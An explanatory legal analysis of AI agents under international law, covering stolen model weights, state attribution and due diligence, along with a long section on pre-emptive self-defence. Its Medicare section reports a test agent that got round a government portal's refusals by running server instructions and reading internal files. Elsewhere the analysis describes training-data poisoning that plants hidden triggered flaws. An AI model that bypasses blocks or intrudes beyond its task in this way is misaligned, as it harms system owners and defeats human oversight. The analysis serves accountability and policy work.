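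The copying isn't armed force, because it causes no damage or comparable effects. It concerns a matter that State B may decide freely, namely whether to share its model. But State A has made no demand, so it hasn't compelled a choice.

State B could argue that it has lost control, since it wanted to keep the model secret and State A has taken that option away. But every theft of a secret takes that option away, so the argument would make all successful espionage a prohibited intervention. Braverman explicitly distinguishes coercion from routine and legitimate information-gathering. Kurosaki also thinks copying weights falls outside the British approach, because it doesn't force any change in government decisions.

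Under the French and African Union approach, State A broke the law as soon as its agent entered the network. This conflicts with the traditional view that espionage doesn't by itself violate international law, a view Kurosaki thinks the African Union and Austria are weakening. Under the harmful-effects approach, there is probably no violation, because the laboratory and its computers still work. Chircop proposes a lower threshold, under which any more than trivial harm violates sovereignty. If State B had export controls on model weights, it could then cite them as evidence that losing the weights was serious.

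The result changes with what the agent does:

| What the agent does | Any unauthorised access | Harmful effects | No separate rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the weights and leaves | Unlawful | Probably lawful | Probably lawful |
| Copies the weights and disables the laboratory's computers | Unlawful | Unlawful | Unlawful only if coercive, for example if it stops an essential service |
| Corrupts training data to plant a hidden flaw | Unlawful | Disputed, at least until the flaw causes harm | Probably lawful |
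| Copies the weights, after which State A threatens to publish them unless State B leaves an alliance | Unlawful | Unlawful if the threat is serious enough to coerce | Unlawful if the threat is serious enough to coerce |

If copying the weights was lawful, State B can still expel diplomats or impose sanctions that break no obligation. It can't take countermeasures, because these require an earlier breach by State A.

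### Why AI might change governments' positions

Kurosaki argues that AI gives more governments a reason to support the ban on any unauthorised access. By January 2026, more than 50 countries had nearly 130 national projects to build AI capabilities free from foreign control. Britain describes its computing infrastructure for AI as a critical strategic asset. The Biden administration created export controls on the weights of advanced models, which the US government rescinded in May 2025. Kurosaki sees a paradox in governments calling these assets vital to national security while holding legal positions that leave the assets open to theft.

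Kurosaki compares stolen weights with the OPM breach of 2015, in which intruders took the background-check records of more than 21 million people. A former director of the CIA called that breach "honorable espionage work". Kurosaki considers weights more important because they are a capability, whereas the records were only information about one. He goes too far when he adds that a state which loses its weights loses the capability, since the laboratory still has its model after someone copies it. The state loses its exclusive use of the model and its ability to stop others from removing the safeguards. That can be a serious loss, but it also happens when a spy copies the design of a weapon.

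Corrupted training data is a better example of the gap he describes. A model with a hidden flaw can behave normally until a particular trigger appears, perhaps years later, so the victim may be unable to prove any harmful effect when the intrusion happens. A ban on unauthorised access would apply immediately, but it would not cover every method. Kurosaki cites research showing that an attacker could have corrupted parts of major training datasets for $60 by buying expired web addresses that the datasets still linked to, which doesn't require breaking into anyone's network.

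Kurosaki claims only that the United States' legal position conflicts with its AI policies, not that it must accept the stricter rule. The conflict may last, because valuable AI models give a government more to protect at home and more to steal abroad. A country with strong intelligence services might prefer to protect its own weights with better security and stay free to copy those of others.

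## When does a state answer for what an AI system does abroad?

In the example of the stolen model weights, the AI agent's acts were assumed to be acts of State A. In practice this is often disputed, because the system may belong to an army, a contractor, or a company that no government directs. The rules for settling the question are in the Articles on State Responsibility, which the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, completed in 2001. The Articles aren't a treaty, but courts and governments treat most of them as customary law.

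### Attribution and breach

Under Article 2, a state commits a wrongful act if the conduct is attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations. "Attributable" means that the law treats the conduct as the state's own. A tax inspector's audit of a bakery is an act of the state, but it breaches no international obligation. A burglary at a foreign embassy is a serious wrong to the embassy, but it isn't an act of the host state. The Articles set no general requirement of damage or intention. Whether either matters depends on the obligation, which is why lawyers can argue about whether the ban on force requires intention.

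Cybersecurity analysts use the word "attribution" for a different task, working out who carried out an attack. Csernatoni and Pawlak (2026) explain in *When AI Agents Attack* that AI agents make this harder because one person can run thousands of them, often with nothing to distinguish them from human users. About 17,000 people were behind the 1.5 million accounts on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026. Identifying the operator is not enough to hold a state responsible. Australia knows which company ran the agent that broke into its Medicare statistics portal in June 2026, but it would still need to show a link between the break-in and a state.

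### Five routes to attribution

The Articles set out several ways in which conduct becomes an act of the state. Five of them matter most for AI systems:

- Article 4 covers state organs, such as ministries, courts, police forces, armies and local councils, at every rank.
- Article 5 covers bodies that are not organs but that the law empowers to exercise public authority, such as a company that runs a prison. It applies only while the body is using that authority.
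- Article 7 covers organs and Article 5 bodies that exceed their authority or disobey instructions while acting in their official role.
- Article 8 covers private people or groups who act on a state's instructions or under its direction or control.
- Article 11 covers conduct that a state acknowledges and adopts as its own afterwards.

In 1929, a claims commission applied the idea behind Article 7 to a case from the Mexican Revolution. Mexican officers had shot a Frenchman, Jean-Baptiste Caire, after he failed to hand over money they demanded. The commission held Mexico responsible because the men had acted as officers and used the means their position gave them.

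The standard example of adoption is the seizure of the American embassy in Tehran in November 1979. The ICJ held that the militants' initial attack was not an act of Iran, but that the occupation became one after Ayatollah Khomeini approved it and the Iranian authorities decided to continue it. Praising a private act usually isn't enough for a government to adopt it.

The Commission wrote these rules for people and institutions, and Article 8 refers only to a "person or group of persons". An AI system has no legal personality, so lawyers would naturally treat it as equipment, like a missile or a mine, and ask who put it to use.

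### How much control is enough?

Most disputes about Article 8 concern the word "control". The United States had funded, armed and trained the contras and helped to organise them and choose their targets, but in *Nicaragua* the ICJ still refused to treat their killings and kidnappings as American acts. The court required proof that the United States had "effective control" of the particular operations in which the abuses took place. It did attribute the mining of Nicaragua's harbours to the United States, because the people who laid the mines were paid by the United States or acting on its instructions, and American agents supervised them.

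In 1999 the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia chose a looser test. Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb, was on trial for crimes in Bosnia, and some of the charges depended on whether the war there was international. The appeals judges ruled it was, because Belgrade had "overall control" of the Bosnian Serb army. A state has overall control of an organised armed group if it finances or equips the group and helps to plan or coordinate its military activity, even if it never orders a specific act. For individuals and loosely organised groups, the judges still required specific instructions from the state.

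The ICJ rejected overall control as a test of state responsibility in the Bosnian Genocide case of 2007, which concerned the murder of more than 7,000 men and boys at Srebrenica. It said the test stretched the link between a state's organs and its responsibility almost to breaking point. Serbia had paid and supplied the Bosnian Serb army, but the court found that Serbia had neither directed nor effectively controlled the genocide. It also found that the Bosnian Serb forces did not depend on Serbia so completely that they were in effect one of its organs.

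Antonio Cassese, one of the judges in *Tadić*, replied that effective control is almost impossible to prove when a state works through a secretive armed group. He had a point, since a government can give a proxy everything it needs without putting specific orders in writing. But under the overall control test, a state that helped plan a rebel campaign would also answer for massacres it neither ordered nor expected. The ICJ's effective control test remains the leading one for attribution.

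Both tests concern a state's control over people, not whether anyone controls a machine. If a government directed every stage of a contractor's operation, that would satisfy Article 8 even if the contractor had little idea what its software would do next.

### Three systems under the five articles

| Route | An army's AI system | A contractor's AI system | A private company's agent, on nobody's orders |
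|---|---|---|---|
| Organ (4) | Yes | Only if the contractor is completely dependent on the state | No |
| Public authority (5) | Not needed | Yes, if the law gives the contractor public powers and it is using them | No |
| Beyond instructions (7) | Yes | Yes, if Article 5 applies | No |
| Instruction, direction or control (8) | Not needed | Yes, if the state ordered or controlled the operation | No |
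| Adopted afterwards (11) | Not needed | Possible | Possible |

Nayak, Malik and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms*, argue that Article 4 attributes an army's use of an AI system to the state, however autonomous the system is. The conduct of a state organ is the conduct of the state, whether a human or a machine carried out the act. They criticise other writers for relying on Article 8 and its demanding control test, which a victim needs only when the state deploys the system through an outside party.

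This is convincing for a system that malfunctions. Suppose a military cyber unit sends an agent to map a foreign power company's network, and the agent shuts down the grid. The state would be responsible if a soldier had exceeded orders in the same way, so it would be odd to excuse the state because it had used software. Nor could the state rely on the usual limit on Article 7, which excludes private acts such as a soldier robbing a shop while on leave, because a military AI system doesn't act in a private capacity.

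The claim is weaker if the army loses control of the system altogether. If another state's hackers take it over and use it to attack a third country, the attack looks more like their act than the army's, as it would if they had stolen a missile. Attribution also doesn't establish a breach. If the ban on force requires intention, an accidental blackout could be an act of the state without being an unlawful use of force.

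*Governing AI Agents Globally*, published on Just Security by the Partnership on AI, a non-profit, appears to take the opposite position, describing AI agents' actions as "not directly attributable to a state". This is true of an agent that a private company runs for its own purposes, but it is too broad if it is meant to include military systems.

Contractors are harder to classify, and the United States may soon provide real cases. Just Security's *AI-Cyber Operations* describes a presidential memorandum of August 2026 that creates a programme for private firms to carry out cyber operations against foreign criminal groups, under federal control and oversight. The memorandum bars operations likely to kill or seriously injure people or to amount to a use of force, but it does not exclude AI agents.

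Suppose a firm in this programme sends an agent to disable a ransomware gang's server in another country, and the agent spreads into a hospital's network. If the firm was exercising public authority under American law, Articles 5 and 7 make the United States responsible even for the spread into the hospital, which nobody authorised. A private firm would normally commit a crime by breaking into criminals' computers, which suggests that the authority is public, though the United States might dispute that a memorandum can grant such power by law.

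If only Article 8 applies, the result is less certain, because Article 7 doesn't cover private actors who act on a state's instructions. According to the Commission's commentary, a state that gives lawful instructions to a private party doesn't generally take on the risk that the party will carry them out unlawfully. The result depends on whether the excess was incidental to the mission or clearly went beyond it. Spreading through a network connected to the gang's server could easily be incidental. Close federal supervision would also make it harder for the government to deny that it controlled the operation.

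### Proposals to attribute in layers

Malik, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems*, propose establishing attribution at three levels. At the technical level, evidence such as reused code identifies the state whose system acted. At the operational level, a record of the authorisation identifies the unit or commander who deployed it. Attribution at the command level depends on whether the commander knew or should have known what kind of acts the system would carry out, and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent unlawful ones.

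The proposal's fourth level would have no legal force abroad. A government would have to notify a committee of its own legislature within 72 hours of authorising an offensive autonomous system that might affect civilian infrastructure. The committee could question the officials who reviewed the system and publish a redacted finding. But of the six national oversight bodies examined, at most one could lawfully receive such a notice today. Some of the laws that give these committees access to secrets also deny them information about current operations.

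Applying the scheme to past cases shows that the evidence is usually uneven. In 2017, the malicious code NotPetya did an estimated $10 billion of damage. American prosecutors identified six Russian military intelligence officers, but nobody outside Russia has seen a record of who authorised the code to spread beyond Ukraine. For Stuxnet, the technical evidence is strong, but no authorisation record is public.

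These gaps matter much less for holding a state responsible than for prosecuting a commander, because a victim has to show only that some organ of the state acted, not which officer signed the order. If a tribunal required a deployment record, governments would benefit from keeping theirs secret.

Malik and colleagues also doubt that holding commanders responsible would work. They cite the *Blaškić* case, in which the Yugoslavia tribunal's appeals judges rejected negligence as a basis for a commander's guilt. The commander must have had information that gave notice of crimes, and a system acting at machine speed may produce no such information before the harm is done. The International Criminal Court's statute does let judges convict a military commander who "should have known", but it is unsettled whether knowing a system's general capabilities would be enough.

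Nayak and colleagues also propose treaty language. A state that authorises an autonomous cyber weapon would answer for the harm the weapon causes within its authorisation, unless the state proves both that the system scored highly enough for human control when it was deployed and that the harm came from an action outside its programmed limits. The score is a weighted average of five marks, for how well the state understands the system, can predict it, can stop it and can audit it afterwards, and for how much time it has to step in. Stuxnet scores 0.44 out of 1. The pass mark for a target that is 85 per cent likely to be civilian is 0.875. Nayak and colleagues acknowledge that the weights are illustrative.

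The exemption could leave victims worse off than they are now. Article 7 already makes a state answer for soldiers who exceed their orders, however well it trained them. Under the proposed treaty, a state that supervised its AI system well could avoid responsibility for the same kind of excess.

### The Medicare breach

In June 2026 the American company OpenAI assigned an AI agent to research public spending on medicine. According to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*, the task was part of an internal test of the agent's capabilities. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and text messages the government later tabled in parliament, reports that the agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. The agent tried to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare and failed. It then turned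 to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a public website about Australia's national health insurance scheme.

The website refused some of the agent's requests. The Cyprus Mail reported that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, told reporters the agent "didn't accept no for an answer" and got round the blocks. OpenAI later explained that the agent had found a way to make the server run instructions sent through the public reporting page, without an account or password. The agent read parts of internal program files and settings, listed other files, and created a small test file and read it back. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records, deleted anything or kept a way back in. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, said that the portal held only aggregated figures.

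The agent got in on 18 June US time, early on 19 June in Canberra. OpenAI discovered the intrusion on 11 August, while reviewing past activity by its models. It told Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, on 10 September, 84 days after the entry. It sent the notice to an email address meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff opened the email the following afternoon and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office heard about it about four days after that. Albanese disclosed the breach on 23 September in New York, where he was attending the UN General Assembly.

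Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI confirmed its agents had accessed data within at least five federal and state government websites, some of it non-public. The company has notified more than 100 organisations around the world about incidents in which its agents did things nobody had intended.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October and said the company had delayed because it wanted to understand the facts first. He agreed that Australia might never have discovered the Medicare breach if OpenAI hadn't sent the email. He promised immediate notification in future and a review of agents' activity going back to November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). OpenAI and its competitor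 Anthropic both told the inquiry they would welcome mandatory reporting.

On 10 November the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review by its own agencies. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes plans for an AI safety regulator with power to impose significant penalties, and a possible new crime of failing to take reasonable steps to stop an AI model from causing harm. Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) reports that the review also told the government to consider making it compulsory to report "misaligned behaviour or agentic cyber incidents" within a time limit. The government published the recommendations but not the report. On 23 November it released almost 100 pages of correspondence at a senator's request. It plans AI safety legislation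 for 2027.

Nobody has charged OpenAI. The federal police told the parliamentary inquiry that they hadn't opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. Albanese didn't answer directly when asked whether the company had escaped charges because it had broken no law.

### Is the United States responsible?

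The Medicare breach is probably not attributable to the United States under any of the five articles. OpenAI is a private company, not a state organ. It has an agreement to supply AI to the Pentagon, but Article 5 depends on what the company was doing at the time, and testing its own model on questions about health spending isn't an exercise of public authority. Article 7 doesn't apply for the same reason.

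Article 8 would apply only if the United States had instructed, directed or controlled the intrusion. In the Lowy Institute's *Hostile acts without intent*, Cory Alpert, who studies AI and democracy at the University of Melbourne, notes that nothing suggests Washington ordered it and that OpenAI doesn't appear to have ordered it either. Taxing, regulating and buying from a company don't give a government effective control of its research. The looser test from *Tadić* wouldn't help Australia, because Washington had no part in planning or coordinating the agent's work. Article 11 would apply only if the United States adopted the intrusion as its own, and no report suggests that it has. These conclusions don't depend on the agent's autonomy, though evidence of a secret government role would change them.

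### What due diligence would require

A state can still be responsible for its own failure to act. In the Corfu Channel case, the ICJ never decided who had laid the mines, but it held Albania responsible because Albania must have known about them and gave the approaching ships no warning. Albania's coastal lookouts would have noticed anyone laying the mines. The court said that no state may knowingly let others use its territory for acts that violate the rights of other states.

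The Bosnian Genocide case shows how this kind of duty can apply even when an act cannot be attributed to the state. The court did not attribute the massacre to Serbia, but Serbia had influence over the killers and knew of a serious risk, so it had to use the means reasonably available to it to prevent genocide. The court held that Serbia breached this duty because it did nothing. That duty came from the Genocide Convention, however, and a general duty covering computer networks is less well established. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* accepts one, while Britain and Israel have questioned whether it exists in customary law. Australia has said only that a state which knows of unlawful cyber activity from its territory "should" take reasonable steps to end it. *Governing AI Agents Globally* says only that states "arguably" owe a duty of care when they allow people to develop and deploy AI agents on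 their territory.

If the duty exists, Australia would have difficulty showing what the US government knew. OpenAI itself learned of the breach only in August, and a company's knowledge isn't automatically its government's. In 1949 the ICJ refused to presume that a state knows everything that happens on its territory, although it allowed a victim to rely on inference. There was also less public warning in June 2026 than a month later, when OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. Researchers have since found that OpenAI's models attempted intrusions in May, as Common Dreams' *Australian Officials Investigating OpenAI's Hacking of Country's Universal Healthcare System Portal* (2026) reports, but nobody had disclosed those attempts at the time. A similar breach today would be much easier to foresee, at least in general terms.

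The harm was also slight. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* limits the duty to operations with serious adverse consequences, and Albanese called the direct implications of the breach "minor". The case would be far stronger if an agent shut down hospital payments.

If a state knew enough about a serious enough risk, due diligence would require it to make reasonable efforts, not to guarantee that no agent ever escapes. The US government could require developers to contain and monitor agents during tests, and it could investigate intrusions and warn the affected country. To give those warnings reliably, it would need a law requiring companies to report intrusions, because it may not otherwise learn of them in time. OpenAI waited 30 days between discovering the Medicare breach and sending its email. The duty could also fall on another country if the agent was running on servers there, because the duty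 depends on territory and infrastructure rather than the company's nationality.

### Did anyone call it a breach of sovereignty?

No government appears to have said publicly that the Medicare breach violated Australia's sovereignty. Albanese called it "completely unacceptable" and complained to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Alpert writes that American technology had breached an ally's "sovereign network", but he speaks for himself. Australia's restraint is weak evidence about the law on network intrusions, because it had an alliance to protect and, without a state to accuse, little reason to say whether unauthorised access alone violates sovereignty.

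Alpert thinks that if the agent had come from a Russian or Chinese entity, Australia would rightly have assumed that an adversary had acted deliberately. That may be a sensible intelligence assessment, since the Russian and Chinese governments have more power over their companies, but it isn't enough in law. Australia would still have to show that the foreign government had instructed or controlled the operation, and a Chinese laboratory could lose control of an agent as easily as an American one.

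## May a state strike before it has been attacked?

A state that can show another state has carried out an armed attack on it has a well-established right to use force in return. The case is harder when the attack has not happened yet, because a government that waits may lose a city, but striking first may start a war with a country that was never going to attack.

### What Article 51 requires

Article 51 of the UN Charter preserves the "inherent right" of individual or collective self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Self-defence is collective when other states help the victim. In *Nicaragua*, the ICJ held that they may do so only if the victim declares itself under attack and asks for their help.

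Customary law also requires that force used in self-defence be necessary and proportionate. Force is necessary only if peaceful means would not stop the attack. It is proportionate if it goes no further than defence requires, whether or not that matches the scale of the attack. For example, a state whose border post comes under shellfire may destroy the guns but may not conquer its neighbour. Lawyers disagree about whether a defender may also use force to make later attacks less likely, or only to halt and repel the present one.

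*Operation Epic Fury and the International Law on the Use of Force* (D'Alessandra, 2026) stresses that the defending state must justify its use of force in its immediate report to the Security Council. Failing to report does not automatically make the force unlawful, but the ICJ said in *Nicaragua* that it may suggest the state did not believe its own claim of self-defence.

The right of self-defense lasts only until the Security Council has taken the measures needed to restore peace. *The Best Available Self-Defense* (Khachatryan, 2026) therefore calls it a holding action. Force used after an attack has ended is an armed reprisal, which is unlawful.

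The dispute about striking first is over how to read the word "occurs". On a strict reading, the right of self-defence begins only when the attack does, but an attack can begin before anything explodes, so a defender may shoot down a missile in flight. On a wider reading, the word "inherent" preserves an older customary right to act against an attack that is about to happen. Supporters of this reading usually start with a dispute over an American steamboat.

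### The *Caroline*

In December 1837, rebels against British rule in Canada held Navy Island, on the British side of the Niagara River. American sympathisers brought them supplies on a steamboat, the *Caroline*. On the night of 29 December, a British force crossed to the New York shore, drove everyone off the boat, set it on fire and sent it drifting towards Niagara Falls. At least one American died.

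The quarrel revived when New York arrested a Canadian, Alexander McLeod, for murder in connection with the raid. In 1841 Daniel Webster, the US Secretary of State, told Britain that it had to show a necessity of self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". He added that the force used must not have been unreasonable or excessive. Lord Ashburton, a British envoy, accepted this test in 1842 and insisted that the raid had met it, though he regretted that Britain had not apologised sooner.

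In Webster's formula, "instant" refers to how soon the danger will arrive and "overwhelming" to its size. "No choice of means" rules out force while a warning, an arrest or a protest could still work. "No moment for deliberation" is almost impossible to satisfy literally, since even a raid on a boat across a river has to be planned. Lawyers therefore treat the formula as shorthand for a grave attack that is about to happen and can be stopped only by force.

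The *Caroline* is a weaker precedent than its fame suggests. States could still lawfully go to war in 1837, and the rebels had already started fighting, so Britain was arguably responding to an attack rather than anticipating one. The rebels were also a private armed group, which raises separate questions about the rights of the country they operated from. But in 1946 the Nuremberg tribunal used Webster's words to reject Germany's claim that it had invaded Norway to prevent an Allied landing, and governments still quote them.

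### Imminent attacks and distant threats

Suppose a neighbour has fuelled its missiles and ordered a launch at dawn. Bombing the launchers that night would be anticipatory self-defence, because the attack is imminent. If the neighbour is instead building a reactor that might produce material for a bomb in five years, bombing the reactor would be preventive, because the danger may be serious but nobody has yet decided to attack.

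"Pre-emptive" has no settled meaning. A UN panel used it in 2004 for action against imminent attacks, while the US government had used it in 2002 for action against much less certain threats. A government that calls its strike pre-emptive may therefore mean that it expected an attack within hours or within years.

### From Osirak to the Bethlehem principles

On 7 June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad that had not yet started up. Israel said Iraq intended to use the reactor to make nuclear weapons. It also argued that it would soon lose the chance to strike, because bombing the reactor once it was running would spread radiation.

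The Security Council unanimously condemned the attack in Resolution 487 as a clear violation of the Charter and said Iraq was entitled to redress. It imposed no sanctions. The United States voted for the resolution but said it objected because Israel had not exhausted peaceful means, which left open whether a state could ever attack a reactor. The raid may also have been counterproductive. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, a political scientist, argued in 2011 that it led Iraq to begin a secret weapons programme.

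After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US National Security Strategy of 2002 proposed adapting the concept of an imminent threat to terrorists and hostile states that sought weapons of mass destruction. It claimed a right to act first "even if uncertainty remains as to the time and place of the enemy's attack". This claim became known as the Bush doctrine. A state that knows neither the time nor the place of an attack can hardly show that it is imminent, so the doctrine allowed preventive force without calling it that. The invasion of Iraq followed in 2003, although the formal US legal case relied mainly on Security Council resolutions rather than on this doctrine. The invaders found no stockpiles of the weapons they had warned about.

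UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan asked a High-level Panel of 16 former officials and diplomats to review the UN's approach to security. In 2004 the panel accepted that a state may act against an imminent attack if nothing else would stop it and the response is proportionate. It said a state worried about a more distant threat should take its evidence to the Security Council. The panel explained that no state could have a right to act preventively on its own because "Allowing one to so act is to allow all." The Non-Aligned Movement, a group of more than 100 mostly developing countries, replied that Article 51 was restrictive and that nobody should reinterpret it.

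In 2012 Daniel Bethlehem, a former legal adviser to the British Foreign Office, published 16 principles on self-defence against armed groups. He proposed judging imminence by all the circumstances, including:

- the nature and immediacy of the threat;
- the probability of an attack;
- whether the attack would continue an existing pattern;
- its likely scale;
- whether the defender would have another chance to act effectively with less harm to others.

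The Obama administration adopted these factors in 2016, and Britain endorsed them in 2017. Under Bethlehem's approach, a state need not know exactly where an attack will happen, as long as it has a reasonable and objective basis for expecting one. Bethlehem was writing about groups that hide among civilians and can attack without moving an army. A hostile state has a territory, a government and armed forces that others can watch, so the reasons for relaxing the test apply less well to it.

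### The case for acting earlier

The best argument for relaxing the imminence requirement concerns nuclear weapons. When armies had to assemble at a border, a state could wait for clear signs of an attack and still defend itself. A nuclear missile can destroy a city within minutes of its launch, and a government can build one in secret. *Operation Epic Fury and International Law* (2026), the U.S. State Department's legal memorandum on the war with Iran, argues that the last effective opportunity to prevent a nuclear attack comes before the hostile state has the weapon.

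Most of the experts behind the *Tallinn Manual 2.0* took a similar approach to cyber operations, according to *Three independent justifications for the U.S./Israeli operations against Iran*, a 2026 post on Duke University's Lawfire blog. They referred to the "last feasible window of opportunity" and asked whether a state that failed to act now would be unable to defend itself once the attack began. They rejected a test based only on timing.

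In *The International Community at a Crossroads Over Iran* (Just Security, 2026), the Israeli legal scholars Yuval Shany and Amichai Cohen also point out that the Security Council could have acted on Iran but did not. Iran's leaders have called for Israel's destruction for decades while funding armed groups around it and developing nuclear technology. Under the strict law, Israel must wait until a possibly fatal attack is imminent, and Shany and Cohen doubt that the threat of retaliation would reliably deter Iran's leaders.

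These are serious points, but a closing window shows only that the defender will find it harder to act later, not that the other state intends to attack. American officials considered striking China's nuclear facilities in the early 1960s, but the United States did not strike before China tested a bomb in 1964. China has never used one in war. Even the *Tallinn* experts assume, in posing their question, that an attack is coming.

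Both sides can also make this argument. A government that sees a stronger enemy moving aircraft carriers towards its coast could say it must use its missiles now, before the enemy destroys them. If each side may act on its last chance, each has reason to fear that the other will strike first.

A state that obeys the strict rule could suffer an attack it might have prevented. It is reasonable to let a state strike earlier when it has good evidence that an adversary has decided to attack. It is much harder to justify a strike based only on the adversary's hostility and growing arsenal.

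### Israel's attack on Iran in June 2025

On the night of 12–13 June 2025, Israel attacked Iran with about 200 aircraft and with drones launched from secret bases inside the country. It hit nuclear sites and missile facilities, and targeted nuclear scientists and senior commanders. The Israeli military called the operation "preemptive". It said Iran was closer than ever to a nuclear weapon, and that this and Iranian leaders' threats put Israel's existence in imminent danger. Israel's ambassador to the UN also claimed to have indications that Iran was planning a new attack on several fronts.

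Marko Milanovic, an international lawyer, concluded within hours that Israel's operation against Iran was almost certainly illegal. Israel had produced no evidence that Iran was about to attack, and he argued that international law had rejected the Bush doctrine of preventive self-defence. Shany and Cohen agreed that preventive self-defence is unlawful, but in *A New War or a New Stage in an Ongoing War* (Just Security, 2025) they proposed that Israel was escalating an existing war. Iranian-backed groups had been attacking Israel since October 2023, and Iran itself had fired hundreds of missiles and drones at Israel in April and October 2024.

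Their approach makes it easier to justify starting the operation but doesn't settle how large it may be. Yoram Dinstein, an Israeli authority on the law of war, held that necessity and proportionality govern only the first decision to use force. Shany and Cohen prefer the more common academic view that both conditions apply throughout a war. Milanovic doubted that occasional missiles from Hezbollah or the Houthis could make it necessary and proportionate to bomb nuclear facilities and kill the military leadership.

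Shany and Cohen replied that a defender may take account of a sharp rise in the danger. They also acknowledged that the timing of Israel's attack seemed to depend partly on opportunity, because Israel had damaged Iran's air defences in October 2024 and crippled Hezbollah. Iran's weak defences explain why Israel could attack in June, but they are not evidence that Iran was about to attack.

The United States joined the bombing on 22 June and told the Security Council that it was acting in collective self-defence of Israel. The fighting stopped two days later.

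### The attack of February 2026

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, with nearly 900 strikes in the first twelve hours. They killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and many senior commanders. American officials gave several explanations. Mike Waltz, the US ambassador to the UN, described 47 years of Iranian hostility as a series of attacks, while President Trump said that Iran was going to attack first.

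Marco Rubio, the Secretary of State, gave a different reason on 2 March. He said Israel was about to strike Iran and that Iran would respond by attacking American forces. In his words, "we were not going to sit there and absorb a blow before we responded". Trump contradicted him within hours, and Rubio later withdrew the claim.

The international lawyer Eliav Lieblich examined this argument in *Double Preemption, Imminence, and the U.S. Attack Against Iran* (Just Security, 2026). He thinks a true bystander might, in theory, be able to act against a state that planned to retaliate against it for someone else's lawful attack. But the United States had planned the operation with Israel for months and had supplied intelligence for the strike on Khamenei. A state can't help prepare an attack and then cite the expected retaliation to justify joining in. It would first have to withdraw from the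 plan and use its influence to stop its ally.

Reed Rubinstein, the State Department's legal adviser, gave the fullest official justification in a memorandum on 21 April, almost two months into the war. Just Security's *On the State Department Memorandum “Operation Epic Fury and International Law”* (2026) credits the department with publishing the memorandum as a legal opinion but calls its timing unusual. The department posted it on its website without sending it to the media, according to ThePrint, an Indian news site.

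The U.S. State Department said that it did not rely on imminence, arguing that the United States, Israel and Iran had been in an armed conflict since at least June 2025 and that a ceasefire for negotiations had not ended it. It claimed that a state in an ongoing conflict doesn't have to show a new imminent attack or reassess necessity and proportionality before each operation. It added that the operation would meet both conditions anyway, given the scale of the threat.

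The memorandum relies partly on a 2016 statement by Brian Egan, then the department's legal adviser, that a state need not reassess imminence before every action against an armed group while hostilities continue. Rubinstein extended the principle to a war against a state. He also used the Red Cross's test for the end of a conflict, under which a conflict ends when the likelihood of renewed fighting can reasonably be dismissed. The Red Cross uses that test to decide how long the laws of war keep protecting people. Those protections should last through an uncertain ceasefire, but it doesn't follow that a right to resume bombing should last as long.

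D'Alessandra rejects the claim of a continuing conflict because there were no active hostilities between the United States and Iran before 28 February. Shany and Cohen defended that argument in 2025 but found it harder to apply in 2026. The ceasefires had ended or sharply reduced the major fighting, and the June bombing had set back Iran's nuclear programme, so the threat they had relied on was less urgent.

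The *Three independent justifications* post defends the operation more broadly. It argues that repeated attacks by Iran and its allies amount to a continuing armed attack and that, even without a continuing conflict, the threat was imminent in the modern sense. By June 2025, Iran had accumulated about 970 pounds of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, within days of the purity a weapon needs. Its air defences were weak but might recover. The post's third justification, Iran's killing of protesters, depends on the separate debate about humanitarian intervention.

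The post quotes Rubio as saying that Iran would have too many missiles and drones for anyone to stop it "in about a year or a year and a half". By his own estimate, the United States still had months to negotiate, gather intelligence or go to the Security Council, which weakens the argument that this was the last window to act.

Most international lawyers who have published on the operation consider it unlawful. Just Security's *2026 The Iran–Israel–United States Armed Conflict In Focus Syllabus Supplement* (2026) lists an April letter in which more than 100 experts called the American strikes a violation of the Charter, along with a reply by Geoffrey Corn and three colleagues. Governments were more divided, with Canada and Australia supporting the operation, Germany and Japan declining to judge its legality, and Spain, Italy, China and Russia opposing it. A government can support an operation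 politically without accepting the legal claim behind it, though such reactions can affect how the law changes.

The victim of an unlawful attack must also obey Article 51. Khachatryan accepts Iran's first strikes on Israeli military sites and American forces as self-defence, but not its attacks on a gas complex in Abu Dhabi or a hotel in Dubai. He applies the same reasoning to the United States after the April ceasefire. On 7 July Iranian forces struck three tankers, and American aircraft bombed Iran that night. In his view, a broken ceasefire doesn't by itself revive the right of self-defence, so the American bombing was a reprisal for a completed breach.

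### How often is a warning right?

The argument for acting early assumes that governments can tell which threats will turn into attacks. Even a good warning system can be wrong most of the time when attacks are rare. Suppose that 2% of periods, such as months, precede an attack. The system raises an alarm in 90% of those periods, and also in 5% of the periods that no attack follows. Over 1,000 periods, the results would be:

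| | Attack follows | No attack follows | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 18 | 49 | 67 |
| No alarm | 2 | 931 | 933 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Only 18 of the 67 alarms, or about 27%, are correct. A government that attacked after every alarm would, in the other 49 cases, attack a country that was not about to strike it. The system catches nearly all real attacks, but there are so many quiet periods that even a 5% error rate on them produces more false alarms than true ones.

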